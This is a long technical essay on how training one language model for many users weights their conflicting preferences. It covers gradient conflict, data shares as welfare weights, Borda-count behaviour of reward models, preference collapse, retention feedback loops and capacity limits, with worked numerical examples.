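# Shared parameters and interference when one AI model serves users with conflicting preferences

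## How one set of parameters comes to serve many users

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. A commercial assistant uses the same parameters to answer many people. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that 500 million people used its ChatGPT assistant each week and acknowledged that "a single default can't capture every preference".

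When developers adjust the parameters to serve some users better, the answers to other users change too. This is called positive transfer if those other users gain, and negative transfer, or interference, if they lose. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Ré, 2020) defines these terms by comparing, for example, how well a network trained only on French and a network trained on both French and Russian handle new French text. For an assistant, groups of users who want similar outputs take the place of the languages.

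An assistant might serve three such groups. One wants blunt feedback, another wants gentle feedback, and a much smaller one writes in Swahili, a low-resource language, meaning one with little training text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the split over tone with a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. The blunt reply is to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one calls the panic normal, then suggests a single practice run and some rest.

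People differ in how direct they want a model to be. In the *Polite But Boring?* (2026) experiment, most comments on a chatbot's direct style were negative, and one participant wanted to watch television just to spite the program, despite knowing its advice was right. Others said only that the politer style was "fine". *LikeBench* (2025), a test of how likable a model is to a particular user, includes seven feedback styles, ranging from blunt truth with almost no softening to generous praise even for mistakes.

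### From raw text to an assistant

Training happens in stages, each starting from the parameters the previous stage produced. The longest stage is pretraining, in which the network receives text and, at every position, assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The loss, the number training tries to lower, is high when the token that came next had a low probability. Training adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, one batch of text at a time. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a family of open models, four of which were trained on the same corpus of 22 trillion tokens, roughly 7% of it multilingual text. A mixture like this largely fixes each user group's data share, the fraction of training tokens that comes from that group, long before anyone uses the model.

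A pretrained network continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers give it further training, called post-training. They first train it on sample instructions with good answers, then on preferences. In the usual method, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes, people rank several responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model toward responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model's parameters directly from the comparisons.

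Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. For SmolLM3, a small open model, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 8 trillion tokens in the main pretraining stage and 37.5 billion in post-training, about 200 to 1. But Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style, so an assistant becomes blunt or gentle mostly at this stage. He also notes that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models. The gentle group's share of that data may therefore depend on whom a contractor hired and what instructions the annotators followed, and it need not match the group's share of users.

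### What one training step does to everybody else

In a training step, the computer runs an example through the network, measures the loss and computes the gradient. The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The computer then moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that would lower the loss. The learning rate, a small number written η, scales that distance.

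This procedure does not confine the change to the user whose example caused it. In a dense network, every parameter takes part in every prediction. The K2 Team's 32B model, for example, uses all of its roughly 32 billion main parameters for each token. A mixture of experts uses only some of its parameters for each token, because it has several parallel blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. A sibling model of this type uses about 4.7 billion of its 36 billion parameters per token. But the router chooses experts for each token, and the design does not reserve any expert for a group of users.

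How much does a step for the blunt group do to the gentle group? Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, give the standard approximation, which holds for small steps:

change in gentle group's loss ≈ −η × (gentle gradient · blunt gradient)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. For a network with only two parameters, a learning rate of 0.1, and a blunt-group gradient of (2, 0), the outcome depends on the direction of the gentle group's gradient.

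| Gentle group's gradient | Dot product | Cosine | Change in gentle group's loss | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.71 | −0.2 | the updates agree |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | the updates are unrelated |
| (−1, 1) | −2 | −0.71 | +0.2 | the updates conflict |

The cosine of the angle between two gradients is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it always lies between −1 and 1. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls two gradients conflicting when their cosine is negative.

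Real training combines the gradients of a whole batch. In the conflicting case, the sum is (1, 1), and a step along it lowers the blunt group's loss by 0.2 and leaves the gentle group's unchanged. If the batch has two blunt examples for every gentle one, the sum becomes (3, 1), and the blunt group's loss falls by 0.6 while the gentle group's rises by 0.2. The gentle group's loss rises because the batch has fewer of its examples, even though no developer decided that gentle users should count for less.

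Yu and colleagues point out that conflicting gradients are not harmful on their own, since following the average still lowers the total loss. They expect trouble when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss surface curves sharply, because a step then helps the dominant task less, and harms the other task more, than the gradient approximation predicts. This argument concerns the total loss, which falls at every step in the two-parameter network even though the gentle group can end up worse off.

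Measurements on real models show that gradient conflict is common but partial. For *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models* (2020), Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov trained small networks on pairs of languages. Early in training, the Arabic and English gradients had a negative cosine, as did the French and English ones, while gradients from two batches of English agreed. Hoang and colleagues fine-tuned larger models on eight languages. In Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the cosine between languages often dropped below zero. In Alibaba's Qwen3, a stronger multilingual model of the same size, it stayed mostly positive with occasional sharp dips. Some conflict also appears within a single task when the wording of the prompt varies. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) reports a mean cosine of about 0.54 between gradients from differently worded prompts, which is clear agreement overall,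 but the prompts still pushed 57% to 64% of the trainable parameters in opposite directions.

### The Pareto front

In the batch with two blunt examples, the increase in the gentle group's loss was avoidable. Yu and colleagues propose removing from each gradient the component that points against the other. For that batch, this gives a combined direction of (2, 3). The blunt group's loss then falls by 0.4 instead of 0.6, and the gentle group's falls by 0.1 instead of rising.

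A model serving two groups of users is on the Pareto front when no change to its parameters can serve one group better without serving the other worse. If some change would lower both groups' losses, the model has not reached the front, and a group may be getting worse results without any benefit to the other. The front depends on what is held fixed, and a larger model or better information about the user can make better trade-offs possible.

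### Four causes of one group's loss

If the gentle group gets worse answers from the shared assistant than it would from its own, at least four things could be the cause, and they need different fixes.

One is unresolved disagreement, where groups want different outputs for the same input and the model has no information about which group it is serving. Nothing in the presenter's message shows which reply the presenter would prefer. No model, however large, can then satisfy both groups every time. Preference training resolves the disagreement with a rule that few developers chose deliberately. A theorem in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that standard reward models, when trained on people's judgments without data on how those people differ, combine the judgments by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many rivals it beats across all voters. According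 to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), that rule favours compromise responses to which no subgroup strongly objects. The presenter may therefore get a mildly encouraging, mildly candid reply that neither group wanted.

Labeling users would remove this cause. Giving the model information about the user or the wanted trade-off, in the prompt or through added parameters, is called conditioning. OpenAI added a form of it after complaints. It made GPT-5 warmer because users had found it too formal, and *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* (Tom's Guide) reported a new backlash. *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (Axios, 2025) reported that the next version added presets, including "Friendly" and "Candid", so that users could label themselves. The Swahili writers need no label for their language, since the model can identify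 it from their messages, but they may well disagree about tone like other users.

Even with labels, a model can run out of capacity, which is how much it can represent at once. Capacity depends on the parameter count or the width of the internal representations. It is binding when the model is too small to serve every group as well as a model of the same size trained for that group alone. For example, the assistant now has to learn a blunt manner, a gentle manner and Swahili, and it may have room to do only two of them well.

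Wu and colleagues show the mechanism in a very simple network, where all tasks pass through one shared block and each then has its own output stage. Each task needs one dimension of the block. If the block has at least as many dimensions as there are tasks, each task can have its own best solution, and the tasks neither help nor hurt one another. With fewer dimensions, the tasks have to share, and some may perform worse. The proof covers a simplified regression problem, and nobody can count the dimensions that "gentle feedback" takes up in a language model, but the same remedy, a larger model, still applies.

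The competition is also easy to see when training data is labelled with preferences. The method in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) trains a model on the same scenario under two opposing preferences, each stated in the input, and uses a weighted sum of the two losses. The weights should matter little if the model can satisfy both preferences, but if it lacks the capacity to do so, they help determine which one it serves less well.

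Conflicting updates can hurt a group even when the model has enough capacity to serve everyone. Parameters that would serve all three groups exist, but training does not reach them, or updates for one group keep undoing updates for another. The order of training can also cause this. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) describes a test that, during a second round of preference training, computes the gradient for the new preference, computes the gradient for the old one on a fixed reference batch, and takes the cosine between the two.

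Different training can reduce this kind of interference. Hoang and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 1,630 examples, each in eight languages. They compared ordinary training with balanced language sampling against three conflict-aware rules for combining gradients. On those languages, the conflict-aware rules scored 0.8 to 1.8 points higher, averaged over four benchmarks. Model size and data were the same, so at least that much of the shortfall under ordinary training came from how it combined the updates. The gain is modest and the models were fairly small, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining shortfall is due to capacity.

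A negative cosine between gradients doesn't by itself show that a model lacks capacity. Wang and colleagues interpret the negative cosines in their models as languages competing for capacity, and they may be right about their small networks. But the conflict was sharpest in the first epochs (passes through the training data), and gradients would also conflict in a model with ample capacity if its users disagreed and the data didn't label which user was which. Enlarging the model while holding everything else fixed is a more direct test of whether capacity is the cause.

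The Swahili group also has little data. The K2 Team had 753 billion tokens of French available for its training mixture, but only 17 billion for Bengali, Urdu, Malayalam and Filipino combined. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the Swahili corpus held 0.2 million sentences, compared with 44.6 million in English. A model trained only on Swahili did better at first than one trained on both languages. Then its results on held-out text worsened, the usual sign that a network is memorizing a small corpus, and the shared model overtook it.

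Swahili speakers may get worse answers than English speakers because the model has less Swahili text to learn from, and still get better answers than a model trained only on Swahili would give them. Other groups don't really cause this gap, although it looks like neglect from outside. More Swahili text would narrow it. A larger model might not, because, as Wu and colleagues explain, a shared block wide enough to end all interference can also end the borrowing between tasks that keeps a small one from overfitting. Adding Swahili text also makes the cause of the gap harder to identify, since it raises Swahili's share of the training data along with its number of examples. If Swahili then improves at the expense of English, some of the gain probably came from Swahili taking up more of the shared capacity.

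### Whether training puts a weight on anyone's welfare

Training lowers an average loss in which some groups count more than others, and a group's weight is how much it counts. Utilitarians similarly judge outcomes by adding up everybody's welfare, and economists multiply each group's gains by a welfare weight before adding them together.

If different training or more data would help the gentle users or the Swahili writers without making the model worse for anyone else, its failure to serve them well looks more like a defect than a judgment about whose interests matter. If a label for each user's preference would settle the disagreement, the developer can ask users for it instead of choosing between the groups. The harder case is when the model's capacity is limited, so that improving its Swahili takes capacity from something other users wanted. In ordinary training, the division of capacity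 depends heavily on the proportions of the data mixture, which somebody may have chosen for quite different reasons. Training loss is also a poor measure of welfare, because it measures distance from a wanted text, and an equal drop in loss may matter far more to one person than to another. If training determines who gets scarce capacity, does it put a weight on someone's welfare, even though nobody chose that weight?

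## Theory: average-loss training counts users by their share of the data

Ordinary training does give each group a weight, and a little algebra shows what it is. Suppose a training set has n examples, of which n_g come from group g. Training lowers the average loss, which is the sum of all n losses divided by n. Averaging within each group first and then combining the groups gives the same number:

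average loss = sum over groups of (n_g / n) × (average loss of group g)

The fraction n_g / n is the group's data share, so a group's weight in training is its data share.

Suppose the assistant's training set has 1,000 examples: 600 from the blunt group, 380 from the gentle group and 20 in Swahili. If the groups' average losses are 1.0, 1.2 and 3.0, the overall average is 1.116. Halving the Swahili loss would lower the overall average by 0.03, and so would cutting the blunt group's loss by 5%. If the model had room for only one of these improvements, minimising the average loss would give no reason to choose one over the other, although the loss would fall by 1.5 on each Swahili example and by only 0.05 on each blunt one.

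If a group's utility is defined as its negative loss, minimizing the average loss maximizes a utilitarian sum in which each group's welfare weight is its share of the data. Reversing the sign works for this sum, but Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, shows that it fails for most other welfare functions. Whether loss measures welfare at all is a separate dispute.

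Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, interpret average accuracy in much the same way. It equals people's average utility if everyone gets one unit of utility from a correct prediction and none from a wrong one, and every welfare weight is 1. They conclude that maximizing accuracy seems neutral but already involves a judgment about how benefits should be distributed. They treat correct predictions as the scarce resource, so the choice of model determines who gets them, and a more expressive kind of model increases the supply.

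Averaging the loss equally over examples still weights each group by its share of the data. But these weights affect the result only when the groups do best with different parameters. If one parameter setting gives every group its lowest possible loss, it also minimizes the weighted sum for any positive weights, so the data shares don't change the best solution.

### Examples count, and people count only through them

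*The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses a famous 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to motivate a reward model that adds up users' utilities. As the paper summarizes it, the theorem assumes that individuals and society both have preferences over gambles that satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever all individuals are, and that society treats people symmetrically. Under these assumptions, social welfare must be the sum of individual utilities, up to a change of scale.

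Training has the right form for this argument, but it gives equal weight to examples instead of people. If group g has N_g people who each contribute c_g examples, the group supplies n_g = N_g × c_g examples, and each person's weight is proportional to c_g. Suppose 100 enthusiasts each rate 50 pairs of answers while 900 other users each rate two. The enthusiasts supply 5,000 of the 6,800 ratings, so a tenth of the users has 74% of the weight, and each enthusiast counts 25 times as much as each other user. Somebody who rates nothing has no weight and benefits only if a contributor wants similar things.

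Pretraining usually averages the loss over tokens, so a long document counts more than a short one, and a sentence counts more in a language that the tokenizer splits into more pieces. Developers could correct for this by dividing each person's total loss by the number of tokens or examples that person supplied, but they would need to know who supplied what.

### A 70/30 disagreement

The weights matter most plainly in an unresolved disagreement. Suppose the panicking presenter's message appears many times in the training data. In 70% of cases a blunt reply follows and in 30% a gentle one, and nothing in the message distinguishes the two kinds of user. Treat the replies as two fixed texts, and let p be the probability that the model assigns to the blunt one. Language models use log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the text that actually followed, so the average loss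 is

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The slope of the average loss is −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.7. The loss there is 0.61, compared with 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.76 at p = 0.9. A model trained to this minimum therefore gives each reply a probability equal to its share of the data. If the software samples replies from these probabilities, users who want blunt replies get them 70% of the time and users who want gentle replies get them 30% of the time.

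The developer can instead have the software always pick the likelier output. Every user then gets the blunt reply, so the 30% who want a gentle reply never get one, even though the parameters and data shares have not changed. Sampling gives the wanted reply in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of conversations, and always answering bluntly gives it in 70%. A utilitarian who counted only satisfied requests would therefore prefer always answering bluntly.

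Developers often use squared loss to train models that output a number. Suppose the output is a degree of bluntness from 0 to 10. The gentle group wants 0, and the blunt group, which supplies 70% of the data, wants 10. Squared loss is lowest at the mean, 7, which neither group wants. Absolute loss, the distance between the output and the wanted number, is lowest at the median, 10.

| Rule | What the users get | Blunt group | Gentle group |
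|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, sampled replies | Blunt 70% of the time | Wanted reply 70% of the time | Wanted reply 30% of the time |
| Log loss, likelier reply | Always blunt | Always the wanted reply | Never the wanted reply |
| Squared loss | Bluntness of 7 | Off by 3 | Off by 7 |
| Absolute loss | Bluntness of 10 | Exactly right | Off by 10 |

With absolute loss, a small change in group sizes can shift the best answer abruptly. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto et al., 2018) gives an example in which one group wants −1 and the other wants 1. If the groups are the same size, 0 is one of the best answers. If one group is even slightly larger, the best answer is whatever that group wants. A group with 49% of the data can therefore have no influence on the output.

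Reinforcement learning from preferences can do the same. In an example from *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024), 51% of raters prefer one response and 49% the other. An accurate reward model scores the first slightly higher, and a language model that only maximizes reward will always produce it. According to *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), a model that always gives the same answer cannot express a lack of consensus.

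In practice, developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which softens the result. For the 70/30 split, the standard formula for the optimum reduces to

final odds of a blunt reply = starting odds × (7/3)^k

where k is larger when the penalty is weaker. From an even start, k = 1 gives exactly 70/30. With k = 2 the blunt reply appears 84% of the time, and with k = 5 it appears almost 99% of the time. The starting model matters too. If it already produced the blunt reply 60% of the time, k = 1 gives 78%. So the gentle group's final share depends on two settings that have nothing to do with how many gentle users there are.

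Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse and show that the distortion persists even with a perfect reward model. They propose a different penalty that makes the optimum match the reward model's proportions. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, their measure of mismatch was 1.57 with the new penalty, compared with 2.23 under the usual method. Matching the proportions is also a choice about distribution, and it satisfies fewer requests, by the count above, than always answering bluntly.

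### What a label changes

Now add a label, so that each example says whether the user is blunt or gentle. The model can assign one probability to the blunt reply for blunt users, p_b, and another for gentle users, p_g. The average loss becomes

−0.7 ln p_b − 0.3 ln(1 − p_g)

Each term now contains its own unknown, so a term's weight does not affect which value minimizes it. The first term is smallest as p_b approaches 1 and the second as p_g approaches 0, so each group gets the reply it wants, whether the split is 70/30 or 99/1.

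*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) uses the same reasoning to analyse language models that developers repeatedly retrain, partly on text from earlier versions. With log loss, training solves a separate problem for each context, the text before the next token. A context can become more or less common between rounds without changing its solution, as long as every relevant context still occurs.

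The result assumes that the model has enough capacity to give each context its own answer, enough data to learn what each group wants, and enough training to reach the optimum. If p_b and p_g depend on shared parameters and the model is too small to set them independently, the 0.7 and 0.3 data shares matter again. A group with 1% of the data supplies about 1% of the gradient in an average step, so the model may learn that group's preference late.

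Many prompts partly reveal what kind of user wrote them. Their vocabulary, for example, can hint at the user's expertise. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) describe how this can mislead a reward model when people rate answers to their own prompts. Medical experts ask more niche questions than other people and like detailed answers full of jargon. A reward model trained on their ratings can learn that niche questions call for jargon. A patient who asks such a question then gets an answer written for doctors.

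In this case, without a label, the patients' weight depends on their share among people who send that kind of prompt, which could be tiny even if most users are patients. A group can therefore have a large weight on one topic and almost none on another. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend estimating preferences conditional on the user's characteristics, which requires data from each kind of user on each kind of prompt.

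### Preference training counts comparisons

Preference data raises a further problem, because people usually report only which of two responses they prefer. *Distributional Preference Learning* uses the term hidden context for information that affects these judgments but that the reward model does not receive. Examples include the rater's identity and the instruction the rater followed, when some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness.

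*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a short proof of the theorem that standard reward models rank responses by Borda count. The reward model gives each response a score, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers one to the other. At the lowest loss, each response's predicted average win rate must equal its actual win rate, since otherwise a small change to its score would lower the loss. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank responses by how often they beat a randomly drawn rival, which is the Borda count.

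The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can score every response independently. Neither assumption holds in practice, so real reward models approximate the theorem's result.

*Distributional Preference Learning* illustrates the consequences with a college-admissions assistant whose customers are mostly from high-income families. These customers prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention the grants less. Suppose that 80% of customers are high-income and that reading about the grants lowers each one's utility by 1 unit, while each low-income student gains 20. Mentioning the grants raises average utility by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, but answers that mention them lose 80% of the comparisons with answers that don't.

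The reward model departs from the utilitarian sum here because a comparison doesn't record how much the outcome matters to the person making it. In effect, Borda count replaces a person's utility for a response with the response's rank among all the responses that person might see, and averages those ranks. A low-income student can rank the grant information first but can't show how much more it matters to them than the other responses. Another of the paper's theorems shows that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even an unlimited number of them.

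The two rankings agree in some cases, for instance when people's differences are independent and equally spread out for every response. Ignoring intensity also has an advantage, since a model that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Rosenfeld and Xu instead consider weighting each correct prediction by its value to the user, but point out that users would then have a reason to exaggerate.

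Borda count can also reject the option that a majority ranks first. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), five people rank three colours. Two of them rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Red comes first with 7 pairwise wins, ahead of blue with 6 and green with 2.

Including green changes the winner, even though nobody ranks it first. Without green, blue beats red three to two. So the winner can depend on which alternatives the developer included. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* raises a related concern about near-duplicates. Language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and adding them to the comparison set can change other answers' scores even if people's preferences stay the same.

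Many developers reduce the ratings for each pair to a single majority verdict before training the reward model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* shows that this produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. For the five people, blue wins two contests, red one and green none, so this step changes the winner from red to blue. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooling many people's comparisons doesn't reveal a neutral human preference. The resulting score depends on how the developer sampled the comparisons, the assumed model of choice and the loss. Direct preference optimization has the same problem, since it also pools the comparisons.

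Raters who understand the rule can also exploit it. If the three blue supporters claim to prefer green to red, red's score drops to 4, green's rises to 5, and blue wins with 6. Each comparison is in effect a vote, so a rater who submits more comparisons has more influence.

### How much a group's own data helps

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose a formula for how a group's loss depends on the amount of data:

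loss of group g ≈ σ_g² / n_g^p + τ_g² / n^q + δ_g

The first term shrinks as the group's own examples accumulate, the second shrinks as the whole training set grows, and the third does not depend on the amount of data. The exponents p and q set how quickly the first two terms shrink, and σ_g and τ_g set their scale. If each group had a separate model, τ_g would be zero, since other groups' data could not help. If group membership did not matter for the task, σ_g would be zero.

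They fitted the formula to five prediction tasks, allowing the exponents to differ by group. On a small image task grouped into animals and vehicles, only a group's own examples mattered noticeably. On book reviews grouped into history and fantasy, the total amount of data mattered more. The tasks used image classifiers and simpler statistical models, so the fitted numbers don't carry over to language models.

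Neither of the first two terms can increase with more data, so with n_g fixed, adding other groups' examples can only lower a group's predicted loss or leave it unchanged. The formula can therefore describe positive transfer but not interference. It accounts for the Swahili writers' shortage of text but not for any harm from competition with English.

Under the formula, if two groups differ only in size, average loss across the population is lowest when each group's share of the data is proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(p + 1). With p = 1, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply 25% of the data, even though the goal counts everyone equally. Returns diminish, so an extra example from a group with few examples helps more than one from a group with many. A developer who uses whatever data is available may therefore serve small groups worse than minimizing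 average loss would justify.

But the best share is hard to estimate. Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews per genre and used it to recommend shares for a larger dataset, this time aiming to help the worse-served group. Over ten repetitions with 40,000 new reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%. They also found that the average loss often barely changed across a wide middle range of data shares, while each group's loss changed considerably, so a developer who tracks only the average may miss large shifts in who is served well.

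More data for a group does not always help it much. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) finds that the makeup of the training data is crucial to a group's results in some cases and irrelevant in others. It proposes predicting which case applies from how separable the groups are in the model's internal representations.

### When badly served users leave

So far the data shares have been fixed. If a company retrains a model on data from its current users, the model's own performance can change them. Hashimoto and colleagues describe this with a simple model that proceeds in rounds:

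1. Training minimizes the average loss over the current users, one example per user.
2. Each group experiences its own average loss under the new model.
3. A fraction of each group stays, and that fraction is smaller when the group's loss is higher.
4. A fixed number of new users joins each group.
5. The group's new share of all users becomes its data share in the next round.

A group's expected size at the next step is its current size times the fraction that stays, plus the newcomers. Each user supplies one example, so this theoretical model does not cover users who contribute much more data than others.

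Their simulation used two groups and a classifier that separates two kinds of point with a straight line. One line served both groups well, but the best line for either group alone was only 50% accurate on the other. Each round, 1,000 new users joined each group, and users left in proportion to their group's error rate. Both groups started with high accuracy. Random fluctuations then left one group slightly smaller, and training improved the larger group's accuracy while lowering the smaller group's. After 500 rounds, the smaller group supplied almost none of the data.

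If 1,000 new people from each of two groups try a service every round, the groups can still end up very different in size. A group that loses half its users each round settles at about 2,000 people. If the other group's error rate is 1% and its users leave at that rate, it grows toward 100,000. The smaller group then supplies about 2% of the training examples.

The collapse requires interference. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that an equal division is unstable if lowering one group's loss raises the other's by enough, relative to how sharply users react to loss. Suppose one group wants −1, the other wants 1, the loss is squared and retention falls exponentially with loss. Any disturbance then eventually ends the equal division, and the only other equilibria give one group exactly what it wants. With absolute loss, no retention pattern makes the equal division stable. A model that could serve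 both groups fully would not meet the condition, since it could improve service for one without making it worse for the other.

The researchers also trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets, varying the proportion in African-American English, and had 1,000 paid workers retype tweets with them. Workers then said how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using such a system. In a simulation built on these answers, about 70% of those assigned African-American English tweets stayed with ordinary training, compared with 85% under a training rule that gave high-loss examples more weight. But the workers weren't deciding whether to leave a real service, and they weren't necessarily speakers of the dialect, since the researchers assigned the tweets.

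*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) extends the analysis to rules meant to make decisions fair. Some common fairness rules can also widen the gap over time if they equalize something other than what makes users leave. Equalizing losses can keep the groups' shares stable if users leave because of their losses, but it may not if they leave for another reason.

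An AI assistant may fit the model only loosely. Lambert describes professional workforces supplying preference data, which implies that when a user who prefers gentle answers cancels a subscription, the next training set need not lose any ratings that favor gentle answers. The feedback loop is more plausible when a developer trains on its own users' ratings, and stronger still if the most satisfied users also rate the most answers.

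## Theory: how a network divides limited capacity among users

Each group's share of the data affects the best solution only when the model can't serve every group fully. Some groups must then be served less well, and the shares help determine which ones. Wu and colleagues analyse a network small enough to work this out exactly.

### Room for everyone

In that network, the shared block condenses an input of d numbers into r numbers, and the output stage of each of the k groups combines these into the one number that the group wants predicted:

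prediction for group i = x · B · A_i

Here x is the input, B is a table of shared parameters with d rows and r columns, and A_i is a list of r parameters that only group i uses. The width of the shared block is r. Training lowers the sum of the groups' squared errors. Because each group has its own output stage, this network has no unresolved disagreement, and any conflict between groups comes from the shared block.

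A model trained for group i alone would learn a list of d coefficients, θ_i, called here the group's need. The shared network replaces θ_i with B · A_i, which is always a weighted sum of the columns of B. If r is at least k, each column of B can hold one group's need, and each output stage can pick out its own column. Every group then gets the same predictions that a separate model would give it. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) note in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* that the Pareto front then shrinks to a single point, which training can reach whatever the groups' weights, and that this also holds for nonlinear networks that are wide enough.

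When the shared block is as wide as the separate models combined, the groups don't interfere with each other, but they don't help each other either. Each output stage can fit its own group's data as closely as a separate model would. Wu and colleagues recommend making the shared block narrower than that, so that small groups still learn from other groups' data, which protects them from overfitting.

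If r is smaller than k, B has fewer columns than there are needs. Three needs can still fit into two columns if one is a linear combination of the other two, so the number of independent needs matters more than the number of groups. If all k needs are independent, at least one group gets worse predictions than it would alone.

### Three groups and room for two

Suppose the blunt, gentle and Swahili groups supply 60%, 30% and 10% of the data, and the shared block has a width of 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that their needs are unrelated (perpendicular, as lists of numbers) and equally strong, and that their inputs vary in the same way. Let m be the fraction of a group's need that the shared block captures. A group's loss is then 1 − m, and the three fractions can add up to at most 2. Training minimizes

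0.6 × (1 − m_blunt) + 0.3 × (1 − m_gentle) + 0.1 × (1 − m_Swahili)

Each unit of capacity given to a group lowers this sum by the group's data share, however much capacity the group already has. So the best solution gives the group with the largest share all the capacity it can use, then does the same for the next largest, until the capacity runs out.

| Capacity (blunt, gentle, Swahili) | Group losses | Average loss |
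|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.10 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.30 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.60 |
| 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.33 |

The Swahili group supplies a tenth of the data and gets no capacity. It would still get none if its share rose to 29% and the gentle group had 31%. Capacity depends only on the ranking of the groups, so a group's capacity can stay the same through large changes in its data share and then jump from none to full after a small change.

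The strength of a need matters as well as its share. If the Swahili group's coefficients are twice as large, ignoring them adds four times as much squared error. Its term is then 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, above the gentle group's 0.3, so the Swahili group takes the gentle group's place. The two would tie if the Swahili group's squared coefficients were three times as large. Strength here means only the size of the numbers to predict, not how much the predictions matter to anyone.

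With a width of 3, all three losses fall to zero, even if the shares are 98%, 1% and 1%. Wu and colleagues calculate that when k unrelated needs have equal strength and weight, a network of width r is left with an error of k − r, one unit for each need that doesn't fit.

### Needs that overlap

Real groups usually want partly similar things. Suppose the shared block has a width of 1 and serves two groups whose needs have a cosine of 0.8, with data shares of 90% and 10%. The best single direction lies between the two needs, very close to the larger group's. It captures 99.7% of the larger group's need and 69% of the smaller group's. If the needs were unrelated, the smaller group would get nothing. A minority that resembles the majority can therefore do fairly well in a model too small for both, while the majority loses almost nothing. A cosine of −0.8 would give the same result, because an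 output stage can reverse the sign of the shared block's output.

Sharing parameters can hurt even when users have similar needs. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, two tasks had almost the same coefficients (cosine similarity of about 0.96), but their inputs varied mostly in different directions. Adding data from the second task worsened predictions on the first until there was a lot of it. When the inputs varied in the same way, the second task's data helped.

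They also trained a text network on six classification tasks, trying widths between 5 and 500. The best shared network had a width of 100, while the best separate networks had widths adding up to 1,205. The shared network was more accurate than the separate ones on four tasks and less accurate on two. Its accuracy at classifying types of question was 78.7%, compared with 85.7% for the separate network. That separate network also had a width of 100, which suggests that limited capacity caused the drop, though conflicting updates during training could have contributed. A developer who chose the width by overall performance across the six tasks would still have picked the shared network that made question classification worse.

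### The last unit of capacity

In the three-group example, extra capacity is as useful to a group that already has plenty as to one that has none. That assumption makes the outcome all-or-nothing, and it doesn't always hold. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, study how a network divides its capacity among features, meaning properties of the input that it represents internally. (Polysemanticity is the tendency of single neurons to respond to several unrelated features.) The network stores each feature i as a list of D numbers, w_i, and they define the feature's capacity as

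C_i = (w_i · w_i)² / sum over all features j of (w_i · w_j)²

A feature that is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, meaning it gets a full dimension. Two features of equal length that share a single dimension have a capacity of 1/2 each. A feature the network ignores has a capacity of 0. The capacities can't add up to more than D, the number of dimensions.

Total capacity is fixed, so a division isn't optimal if moving a little capacity from one feature to another would lower the loss. At the optimum, a small amount of extra capacity must lower the loss equally for every feature that has part of a dimension. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity would still lower the loss by more than that when the feature reaches its limit of 1. It gets nothing if even the first small amount would lower the loss by less.

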